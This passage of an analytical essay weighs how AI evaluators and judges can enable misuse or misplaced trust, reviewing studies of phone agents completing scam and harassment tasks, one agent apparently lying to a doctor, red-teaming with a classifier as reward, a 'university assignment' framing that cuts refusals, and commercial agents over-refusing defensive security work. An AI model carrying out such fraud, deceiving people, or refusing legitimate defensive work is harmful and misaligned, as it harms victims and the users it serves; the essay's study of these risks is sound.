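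This is evidence against a strong link between general-purpose evaluators and fraud. If an evaluator helps a company build a more capable assistant that refuses most criminal requests, a fraudster may do better with a small, older model that refuses nothing. But refusals can hide ability, and both altered models were small, so the study can't show how much a leading model would help without its safeguards. Among the models that reason before answering, longer reasoning was associated with more helpful responses. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are considerably more capable.

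The figures aren't uplift ratios, because experts estimated what a search would have found, and no group of people attempted the tasks with a search engine alone. The judge could also be wrong. Its agreement with experts on actionability was 0.72, compared with 0.85 between experts, although on information access it agreed with experts about as well as they agreed with each other. High scores were so rare that if the judge wrongly gave a 4 or more to 2% of the responses that didn't deserve it, about a third of the 5.6% would be mistakes.

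### Agents that commit the fraud themselves

An agent can take the steps itself instead of explaining them. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents operate a real phone and real commercial apps. Five agents attempted the same 50 tasks, which were based on violations that Chinese authorities and media had disclosed, including scams, online abuse and fake reviews. Reviewers checked each action before it was carried out and blocked final steps that would have caused harm, such as tapping "send", so a run counted as a success if the agent reached that step.

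| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks refused | Average seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone (open) | 96% | 0% | 89 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 86% | 14% | 320 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open) | 78% | 0% | 58 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 78% | 20% | 272 |
| GPT-5.4-medium | 6% | 76% | 204 |

In a larger test with 144 recorded tasks, almost every agent did best on fraud. GUI-Owl completed 68.0% of the fraud tasks and 48.6% overall. Sun and colleagues explain that many of the fraud tasks consist of ordinary steps, such as sending a message or posting contact details. But an agent can complete such a task without obtaining anyone's money, and the study didn't measure whether the messages would have deceived people.

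The researchers also did the 50 tasks by hand, in 78 seconds on average. GUI-Owl was faster per attempt, but it failed 22% of the time. If its failures took as long as its successes, it needed about 75 seconds for each completed task, only slightly less than a person. Gemini-3.1-Pro cost 21.5 cents a task, about what 78 seconds of work costs at $10 an hour. These agents therefore offer little gain in speed on a single task, but an open agent can run all day on the owner's hardware, with little cost beyond electricity, and the owner can run many copies. That could be a large uplift for a scam that depends on contacting thousands of people, but measuring it would require comparing whole operations, including how soon the apps suspended the accounts.

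Phone agents also provide the most plausible route from a general evaluator to fraud. GUI-Owl's developers started with a general model for text and images and trained it further on phone tasks. An evaluator that accurately recognizes completed tasks could help train such an agent, and sending a scam message takes the same taps as sending an honest one. Sun and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators used in training, so the size of this effect is unknown.

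Evaluators could also prevent some of this harm. GUI-Owl recognized 68.8% of the harmful instructions when the researchers asked whether they were harmful, but refused none of them when given them as tasks. A developer could have the model judge each request before acting on it, but someone who runs an open model to commit fraud would leave that step out.

### Evidence on harassment

The evidence on harassment is thin, and most of it comes from the same phone study. Insults, threats, exposure of private information and similar abuse made up 38.1% of the 144 original tasks. GPT-5.4-medium refused 51.3% of harassment requests at the first step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 32.4% and Gemini-3.1-Pro refused 7.2%. The open agents built for phones refused none. The commercial agents generally refused harassment more often than fraud, probably because an insult is visible in the instruction, while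 a scam can look like an ordinary message.

These rates show that several agents will help with harassment, but they don't establish uplift, because anyone can type an insult without help. An agent could still make abuse worse by repeating it across many accounts or adapting it to the target. Neither this study nor *SafeArena* measured how much more abuse one person could produce that way or how it affected the targets.

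### ChatGPT in two influence campaigns

Laboratory tests can't show what criminals and propagandists choose to do. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two covert campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian campaign ran a fake research center in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The Iranian campaign placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.

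The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly for office work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they wrote reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them produce campaign material with its models. They did create fake leaked documents (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). But much of what the center published was apparently original research by local employees, who didn't know they were working for a Russian operation.

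It is hard to tell how much harm the campaigns did. The operatives said news outlets had picked up their false stories, but people who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate. Antoniuk reports that some of the Russian claims spread far enough to draw official denials, while the AI-written comments in the Iranian campaign seemed to attract little attention.

The operators did not need an automatic evaluator for any of these uses. Writing reports, articles and forged documents takes ordinary skill with language, which assistants have had for years. OpenAI presumably used evaluators to develop the models behind ChatGPT, but that applies to every use of ChatGPT. OpenAI mainly sees what happens in its own accounts, so it could have missed an operator who tested messages on a simulated audience elsewhere. On the available evidence, the misuse was real, but a better evaluator contributed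 nothing specific to it.

### Detectors of abuse in reverse

Some evaluators are more closely connected to harm because they measure it. For example, an abuse detector scores each text, and a platform uses the scores to remove the most abusive ones. Someone who wants abusive text can use the same scores to choose which texts to keep.

Reversing a detector doesn't make it any less informative. Let t be the share of harmless texts that it lets through and f the share of abusive ones. A person who collects the texts it flags gets a share 1 − f of the abusive texts and 1 − t of the harmless ones. The difference between those shares is

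(1 − f) − (1 − t) = t − f

This quantity determines how well a judge's score can be corrected and, in simplified models, whether an assistant learns from it. It has the same value in both directions.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 texts are abusive, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 180 abusive texts and 490 harmless ones, so 27% of the flagged texts are abusive. If a better detector still flags 90% of the abusive texts but only 0.5% of the harmless ones, that share rises to 79%. The improvement prevents the removal of 441 harmless texts, but it also gives a harasser a collection of abuse with far fewer harmless texts mixed in.

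Researchers have used a detector's score as a reward for eliciting offensive text, to find a chatbot's faults. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a much smaller classifier estimated how likely each reply was to be offensive. Before the question writer was trained for this task, 3.7% of its 500,000 questions drew replies that the classifier counted as offensive. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, giving higher rewards for replies that the classifier judged more offensive. The most aggressive version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time.

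That version had also become repetitive, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. The classifier that supplied the reward also counted the offensive replies, so some of the increase could be due to its mistakes. The training changed only the questions, not the chatbot. Perez and colleagues used the results to identify ways to fix the chatbot, such as removing particular examples from its training data.

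The same kind of reward could train a model to write abuse directly, but this would add little to what harassers can already do, since they can get insults from an open model without safeguards. A high score also means that the text resembles what the detector's makers labeled as abuse, not that it would frighten or humiliate a particular person. A platform with the same detector would remove the highest-scoring texts most reliably. Publishing a good detector therefore helps both platforms and abusers, but probably helps platforms more.

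The judge that scored fraud advice could be misused without being reversed, since it already scores material higher when it is more useful to a criminal. This may be one reason Mai and colleagues share their detailed scoring criteria only with verified researchers. Unlike an abuse detector, such a judge offers a platform little protection against the fraud itself, although an AI company could use it to find weaknesses in its own safeguards.

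### How direct the path must be

Under the NeurIPS checklist, authors should point out any direct path to harm, but generic methods for optimizing neural networks are exempt. Its example of a direct path is a better generative model, which could produce deepfakes for disinformation. An evaluator falls between the two because it produces no content but determines which content an algorithm favors.

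A separate item covers safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Lamb and colleagues, who certify safety judges, marked it as not applicable because they released no new models, which is a fair answer given the item's wording. But the item's examples are language models, image generators and scraped datasets, so a researcher who released a new abuse detector might not realize that the item could apply to them.

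Other guidance is no more specific about the threshold. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, asked authors in 2024 to consider whether they saw "a direct path to negative applications". NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* acknowledge that it isn't always possible to draw a clear line between ethical and unethical work, and ask authors to discuss any potential issues.

The harm owed to an evaluator is better judged by what would have happened without it than by the number of steps between the evaluator and the harm. Suppose fraudsters steal $100 million a month with existing tools and would steal $103 million a month with a new assistant. If a better evaluator brings that assistant forward by two months, the evaluator accounts for $6 million in extra losses. Fraudsters would have stolen the other $100 million a month anyway, and losses after the assistant's original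 arrival date would have been the same without the evaluator. If developers could have gained one of the two months by prompting an existing model to act as a judge, the new evaluator accounts for only $3 million. If criminals ignore the new assistant because it refuses their requests, the evaluator accounts for none of the losses.

These amounts are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But the calculation shows why evaluators differ so much in how much harm they could add:

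| Evaluator | Connection to fraud or harassment | What someone could already get by prompting a model |
|---|---|---|
| Checker for Python programs | Very indirect | Often little needed, since ordinary tests do the job |
| Judge of completed phone tasks | Indirect, but scams use the same steps | Probably a usable judge |
| Abuse detector | Direct when reversed | A rough detector, and abuse itself from an open model |
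| Judge of fraud advice | Direct | Nearly as reliable as an expert, given good criteria |
| Reward model trained on changes of opinion | Direct for persuasion, less so for scams | A simulated audience, with uncertain accuracy on real people |

The last two rows differ in what a misuser would find hard to get. Mai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 without training it, so anyone who could write the criteria already had access to a capable judge of fraud advice. The detailed criteria were harder to get, because the researchers developed them with experts. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built for political persuasion depended on more than 56,000 conversations with real people, which a propagandist couldn't get by writing a prompt. Releasing that model or its data would therefore help a propagandist more than releasing another general judge, at least if the model works as well outside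 a survey.

### The case for counting indirect effects

A rule that considers only direct paths could miss harm that many researchers cause together. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues that asking for a direct link between a piece of research and a failure assumes a simple chain of causes. Accidents in complex systems often have many contributing causes, including competitive pressure, weak monitoring and a poor safety culture. The paper is mainly about catastrophic risks and makes this point to defend safety research whose benefits are indirect, but the same reasoning also applies to indirect harms.

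Hendrycks and Mazeika call one such harm a capabilities externality, meaning a general increase in a model's abilities as a side effect of safety work. Learning from people's preferences is one of their examples. Users prefer smarter assistants, so this training also makes a model more capable, though developers may describe it as teaching the model human values. A judge trained on the same preferences would have a similar effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't regard capabilities as good or bad in themselves. They ask safety researchers to measure a method's effect on both safety and general ability, and to show that it improves the balance between the two.

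They also respond to a version of the argument about trust, that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to release models earlier. They think many companies in 2022 had no credible safety efforts, but that researchers should guard against the problem in future.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. They combined the results of 12 ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, and compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Scores on MT-Bench, where language models judge the answers to 80 conversational questions, correlated with capability at 0.79. The ability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, though using a combined score, which is less noisy than a single test, raises the MT-Bench figure somewhat. A developer who raised a model's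 MT-Bench score and called this progress on alignment might therefore just have made the model more capable.

More capable models also tended to have more dangerous knowledge. On a set of questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, where a higher safety score means less knowledge, the correlations between safety scores and capability ranged from −0.81 to −0.88. Ren and colleagues add that popular benchmarks influence where researchers put their effort and money. Together, these findings suggest how a general evaluator could lead to misuse: developers compete for scores that reward capability, and the resulting models have more dangerous knowledge.

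There are good replies to this argument. The correlations don't show that the judge caused any of the improvement, because they compare finished models that differ in size and training, and MT-Bench scores correlated just as closely with training compute. Knowledge about weapons is also different from uplift in fraud, where removing safeguards mattered more than using a larger or newer model. The two papers aren't independent either, since Hendrycks and Mazeika also co-wrote *Safetywashing*.

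The argument could also apply to almost anything that helps people build more capable AI, including faster chips, better programming tools and clearer textbooks. Readers would learn nothing if the maker of each one had to account for fraud. This is the best defense of the NeurIPS exemption. But if every small contribution is exempt, nobody accounts for their combined effect. A company that trains and releases an assistant is better placed to do so than the people who built one of its evaluators, because it knows which models it trained and can test them for uplift before release.

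Researchers who build a general evaluator can still report how it affects capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest, without predicting crimes. Vu and colleagues did this when they measured how much FLAMe improved CodeGen-16B's results, which they rightly presented as a benefit. Finding out whether the same gain helps a fraudster would require an experiment with a control group.

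## Proposed rules for reporting, releasing and relying on evaluators

Researchers and standards bodies have proposed rules for what the maker of an evaluator should report, when people may rely on its scores, and who should have access to it. The rules on reporting and reliance are mostly meant to prevent misplaced trust, and those on access mostly to prevent misuse. These aims can conflict because outsiders need access to an evaluator to find its errors, but they can use the same access to optimize an assistant with it.

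### The LLJ Cards

A detailed proposal for reporting comes from Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*. "LLJ" is their abbreviation for a language model used as a judge. They wrote 45 questions for developers, grouped into five cards that cover the judge's context, criteria, pilot phase, final setup and evaluation. These are the questions that bear on validity, re-evaluation and harm, each with a problem that an honest answer could bring out:

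| Question | What the developer has to answer | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Should anyone evaluate this concept at all? | A personality test written for people may mean little for a language model |
| 13–15 | What are the criteria, where do they come from, and what validated them? | The developer made them up for this test |
| 16 | If the criteria depend on the task, do they suit this one? | A definition of a good news summary may not suit medical notes |
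| 17 | What do the criteria miss? | A judge of success ignores side effects |
| 18 | Whose values do they contain? | Preference data mostly reflect Western and majority views |
| 24–25 | Did the pilot phase test validity and reliability? | The verdict changes when two answers swap places |
| 40 | Are the final scores valid? | The judge accepts more harmful answers when they read like stories |
| 41 | What are the limits of the evaluation? | The developer left out difficult cases |
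| 42 | If the judge stays in use, what is the plan for maintaining or retiring it? | A new assistant's mistakes get past it more often |
| 43 | What harm could incorrect results cause? | A company releases an unsafe assistant |
| 44 | How do its social effects compare with those of the alternatives? | It uses far more computing power than a simple metric |
| 45 | What harm could come from basing decisions or further work on the results? | Training reinforces the judge's mistakes |

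The paper describes correlation with human judgments as common evidence of validity, so a developer could answer question 40 with a single figure for agreement with people. But a reader who wants to correct a pass rate needs to know the evaluator's true and false acceptance rates, how many human labels were used to estimate them, and which assistant produced the labeled answers.

The re-evaluation question doesn't specify a schedule. Re-evaluating with each new version of the assistant would be safest, because error rates change with the assistant. Filling in the cards takes little work, but gathering the evidence for good answers takes much more. If a label takes five minutes, 200 labels per version take about 17 hours.

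The questions about harm mostly concern whether the evaluator's results can be trusted. Question 43 is limited to incorrect results, and no question covers what people could do with a judge that works well. A developer could discuss misuse under Question 45, because "further work" could include training a more capable scammer's assistant, but could also answer it by discussing errors alone. Question 33 even favors openness, since it covers whether the code is public and whether there is an open-source alternative, but not who might misuse them.

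The paper's main text reports no trial of the cards, which come from a review of earlier research. It is therefore unknown whether filling them in helps developers build better judges, or whether reading them makes buyers rely on a score more cautiously. Researchers could test the effect on buyers by showing them all the same score but giving only half of them a completed card.

### Agreement with people as evidence

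The cards respond to an earlier critique, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), which separates two properties of a measurement. A judge is reliable if it gives the same result when the judgment is repeated, and valid if its result reflects what it was supposed to measure. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is reliable but isn't a valid measure of quality.

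The critique argues that people who use judges assume, without enough testing, that judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, scale well and save money. The usual evidence that judges can stand in for people is a correlation between their scores and human ones. That evidence is only as good as the human scores, which researchers have often collected with vague instructions and inconsistent definitions.

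Studies sometimes validate a judge against human ratings that were collected under different instructions. Many use SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. Its annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated fluency, defined as the quality of individual sentences, from 1 to 5. One later study had a judge rate fluency from 1 to 3 under a different definition. Another gave no definition and asked the judge either to choose between two summaries or to rate one from 1 to 10. In such studies, the judge's scores could correlate highly with the human ratings even though the judge and the annotators were answering different questions.

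The critique is a position paper based on a selective reading of well-known studies, so it shows that the usual evidence is weak, not that judges are wrong. It also lists stronger kinds of evidence, such as predictive validity, which for assistants could mean that users of a higher-scoring one get better results. Collecting such evidence takes longer than computing a correlation because someone has to track how users do.

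In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks. They warn that developers usually validate a judge by how often it exactly matches the human label, which overstates how well it tells answers apart because some matches occur by chance.

Take the judge that accepts 95% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, when 70% are good. It agrees with people on 84.5% of answers. A judge that accepted everything would agree on 70%. If the first judge had accepted the same 78.5% of answers at random, it would have agreed on 0.785 × 0.70 + 0.215 × 0.30, or 61.4%. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, is the share of the remaining distance that the judge covers:

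κ = (0.845 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614) = 0.60

Reporting kappa next to raw agreement requires no extra labeling, since both come from the same labels. But kappa combines the two kinds of error into one number, so it can't replace the two acceptance rates.

### RAND's reliability harness

RAND, a nonprofit research institute, released software in February 2026 that tests a judge by altering the answers it sees. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model rewrites each answer in several ways. Some rewrites break the scoring criteria, so the verdict should change. Others only paraphrase the answer, change its length or add blank lines and spaces, so the verdict should stay the same. The program also submits identical answers more than once, then reports how often the judge gave the expected verdict.

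In one experiment, four judges reviewed records of agents from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks. The researchers had altered 16 records to violate the benchmark's criteria and 16 to satisfy them:

| Judge | Violations accepted | Satisfactory records accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

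These are the false and true acceptance rates that a pass rate omits, but the samples are far too small to rank the judges. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance rate is about 14% to 56%. The other three benchmarks used only ten original answers each. On most of the benchmarks, formatting changes caused more failures than wording changes, and developers can easily check for this fault.

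The harness needs only 80 model calls to run eight tests on ten answers. Making good test cases can take more work. People had to edit 14 of the 16 records meant to contain violations, largely because the model making the changes had safety restrictions. Dev and colleagues published the code under the MIT license, which lets almost anyone use and modify it.

The experiments show that the harness finds faults, but not that developers who use it end up with better judges. The benchmark that the paper describes as covering persuasion consists of school essays graded for writing quality, so the results don't apply to reward models trained on changes of opinion. The harness could also help someone cheat by identifying which harmless-looking edits change a judge's verdict.

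### Government guidance and published limits

NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance on automated benchmarks on January 30, 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff, though NIST also sought comments from people who use evaluation reports when buying AI systems. NIST says automated benchmarks can't meet every objective but considers them particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources. Those organizations may also be the least able to check an automated judge against human labels.

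The draft addresses misplaced trust much more than misuse. A comment from Princeton University quotes the draft's stated focus on measuring "model capabilities" and urges NIST to make reliability an objective too. In a separate document, NIST recommends statistical models that often estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely, but these models don't correct for a judge's consistent leniency.

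The cards and the NIST draft help little if readers misunderstand the result. The argument about trust depends on how readers interpret results, but a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly leaves interpretation out.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 34% specified which risks they left out. They recommend specifying these omissions and recording the judge's exact version, prompt and scoring criteria. Both take little effort. An exact record lets other researchers repeat the test after a company updates the model behind the judge, provided the old version is still available.

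Yu and colleagues also propose making scores easier to interpret by multiplying the share of harmful requests that an assistant doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of a collection of real conversations, and 95.1% of requests involving hate or toxicity, which made up 0.14%. That gives about 11 and 69 unrefused requests per million conversations, a sixfold difference, although the refusal rates differ by only 2.7 percentage points.

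The paper's values for two other categories, violence and sexual content, don't follow from its formula. Any errors in the refusal rates also carry over into the results, and a request that isn't refused doesn't always lead to harm. The method is better for comparing risks than for predicting how many people will be harmed.

### Human review and high-stakes decisions

In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early statement about relying on evaluators. They built evaluators for web and phone agents and hoped their work would "supplement, rather than supplant, human efforts". Their main evaluators agreed with the benchmark's own tests or with people on 74.4% to 92.9% of runs.

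The same paper shows why human oversight of scores doesn't address misuse. Pan and colleagues used one of the evaluators to choose training examples for an agent that operates iPhones, and the number of tasks the agent completed rose from 8 to 14 out of 52. Training on all the examples raised it only to 11. If a person had checked the evaluator's verdicts, the training could have been more effective, but that would have made the agent more useful to scammers as well as to everyone else.

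Their hope leaves open which verdicts people should review and who has the final word. People also make mistakes. About 36% of the human demonstrations that Pan and colleagues checked failed at the task, some because the person stopped too early. In the experiment on reporting illegal posts, people followed a single wrong suggestion more often than wrong arguments presented alongside others. A reviewer should therefore decide before seeing the judge's verdict, and should check both the uncertain verdicts and a random sample of the confident ones.

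Several proposals go further and would stop a judge from making important decisions alone. *JEV-as-a-Judge* takes this position, and the LLJ Cards contrast summaries that inform medical decisions with summaries of book reviews. A developer can define "important" more precisely by comparing the resources needed to check an answer with the harm the check might prevent.

In the running example, the judge accepts 785 of 1,000 answers, of which 120, or 15.3%, are bad. If a review costs $2 and always catches a bad answer, reviewing every accepted answer pays for itself when a bad answer does more than about $13 of damage on average ($2 / 0.153). If reviewers catch only half of the bad answers, the threshold doubles to about $26. A wrong book recommendation rarely does that much damage, but a wrong drug dose can do far more.

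This calculation assumes that whoever pays for the review also bears the damage. A company that sells a medical assistant pays the reviewers, but patients suffer most of the harm from the assistant's mistakes, so the company may set the threshold too high. A hospital or regulator could require review instead. That would address misplaced trust, and the labor required is predictable. The benefit is harder to predict because Pan and colleagues didn't test how well people and an evaluator perform together.

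### Licenses and withheld answers

Conference rules that exempt papers on generic methods from discussing misuse leave decisions about access largely to the people who build the evaluators. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) faced such a decision in *CyberDualEval*, which presents a benchmark of 430 tasks based on vulnerable software. In each task, a model has to analyze a flaw, demonstrate it and turn it into an attack. For some tasks, programs check whether the attack works, and an attacker could use the same check as a reward to train a model to write better attacks.

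Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could practice on the benchmark, though they consider this unlikely. They restrict the benchmark to lawful, authorized safety research, warn against unauthorized use, and don't release any trained model. But the paper links to the code on GitHub and describes no vetting of users. A license like this takes almost no effort to add and gives honest companies a clear rule, but it is unlikely to deter someone who already plans to commit a crime.

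In one of their own experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests on a sample of tasks, but only 20.8% when the prompt claimed that the user was doing a university assignment. A stated purpose proves little, because anyone can type one, just as anyone can accept a license. Gated access, where someone checks applicants before letting them in, is a stronger safeguard, but it takes staff time and delays legitimate research.

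Restrictions can also hinder legitimate users more than attackers. Five of the seven commercial models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open models almost never refused and often succeeded. According to the paper, leading commercial agents refused to help with important defensive work while Hugging Face was responding to a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, so the company switched to open models. Withholding an evaluator would have a similar effect if attackers could easily get a substitute.

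Before releasing an evaluator, its developers could test how much more often attacks succeed with it than with the best available substitute. Saebo and colleagues ran a similar test, in which two models attempted attacks with and without a working demonstration of the flaw. For the demonstrations that experts rated most dangerous, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 15 of 27 tasks without the demonstration and 26 with it. For those rated one level lower, its successes rose only from 14 to 17 out of 24.

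Withholding test items is a narrower measure that mainly protects trust in the scores, because an assistant can't memorize answers its developers have never seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has begun a program that tests models on data they haven't been exposed to. However, withholding items also prevents outsiders from checking the answers for mistakes.

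*CyberDualEval* avoids part of this problem in tasks where a model has to steal a secret from a running program. It plants a new random secret for nearly every such test, so publishing the task doesn't give away the answer. But someone could still train a model on the check itself, and that model would learn to steal secrets in general, which is the skill an attacker wants.

### Safeguards on simulated users

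Simulated users raise the question of access even more directly, because a scammer could use one without modification. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* used an automated search to generate instructions that made simulated customers behave more like real ones, for instance by withholding an order number or answering in fragments. Annotators judged these customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for ordinary simulated ones.

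In live chats, an agent trained partly on conversations with these realistic simulated customers completed more of its tasks (36.4% versus 29.5%) and took fewer unwanted actions than an agent trained only with ordinary ones. But a system that passes for a frustrated customer could also deceive a company's support staff.

The paper proposes that future work should screen tasks, filter unsafe content and penalize toxicity and unfairness during the search. It doesn't implement these safeguards, so there is no evidence of how well they work. Its claim that they would "eliminate misuse risk" is too optimistic. Screening could stop an ordinary user of a hosted service from simulating a scam, but someone running the code themselves could remove the screening. A toxicity penalty wouldn't catch a polite fraudster, and it might make the simulated customers less realistic, because real customers sometimes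 get angry.

### Open and restricted release

*Improving the safety of AI evals* gives the broadest advice: anyone planning an evaluation should ask whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and whether a safer evaluation would provide enough information. These questions take little effort to ask, but the article offers no way to measure the benefits or the risks, and no evidence that asking changes what developers do.

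The question is more useful when asked about each form of release separately. A developer could publish an evaluator in full, give access only to vetted auditors, or publish only its error rates. The best choice depends on how much outsiders would learn from access and how easily someone could get a similar evaluator elsewhere to misuse.

Fully releasing a general judge, such as a prompt and scoring criteria for a widely available model, lets anyone measure its error rates on their own assistant, which matters because the rates differ between assistants. It also lets developers train assistants to exploit the judge's mistakes, so the final test still needs a separate judge and new human labels. Full release adds little risk of fraud, since someone planning fraud could already prompt a model to act as a judge.

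If only auditors could use the judge, fewer people would look for its errors. Suppose each person with access has an independent 5% chance of discovering a particular fault. Three auditors would find it 14% of the time, while 100 users would find it more than 99% of the time. The actual gap is probably smaller, because real users often try similar things and good auditors would search harder than a typical user. But for a general judge, the restriction prevents so little misuse that even a small loss of scrutiny is hard to justify.

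Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on changes of opinion, using 56,283 conversations. At nine minutes each, the conversations took about 8,400 hours, which would cost roughly $100,000 if participants earned $12 an hour. The researchers trained the model through OpenAI's service, so they couldn't release its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A full release would therefore mainly mean releasing the conversations, which others could use to train an open version.

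Withholding the conversations would make a propagandist pay to collect new ones. That could deter a small scam operation, but probably not a government. A developer can also publish the data later, but can't take it back once it is out.

Vetted auditors could still check whether the reward model favors false claims and whether it works outside political surveys. Keeping the model on the developer's server wouldn't be enough to prevent misuse, because an auditor could select persuasive replies using only the scores. A seven-turn conversation with 12 candidate replies per turn takes 84 scores, so a limit of 1,000 scores a day would let an auditor test 1,000 replies but select replies for only about 12 such conversations. An auditor could eventually train a copy of the model on saved scores, so the developer would also need to limit the total number of scores.

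| | General judge | Persuasion reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone can test it on a new assistant, and misusers gain little | Anyone can study it, and propagandists avoid the cost of collecting conversations |
| Vetted auditors only | Fewer people find errors, and little misuse is prevented | Auditors can test for falsehoods, and misuse requires a leak or a dishonest auditor |
| Error rates only | Readers can correct some scores, but the rates may not fit a new assistant | The public learns how well it predicts persuasion, but has to trust the developer's figures |

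Publishing only an evaluator's error rates reveals little about how to exploit it, and less than examples of its mistakes would, but outsiders cannot then verify the rates. For a persuasion reward model, useful figures would include how closely its predictions match real changes of opinion and how accurate the replies it selects are.

It is probably better to release the general judge in full, holding back some labeled test items, and to give only auditors access to the persuasion reward model while publishing its error rates. These choices rest on estimates of cost and access, since none of the proposals includes a comparison of release policies. The case for restricting the reward model would be much weaker if a simulated audience running on an open model could select equally persuasive replies, because a propagandist would then not need the conversations.
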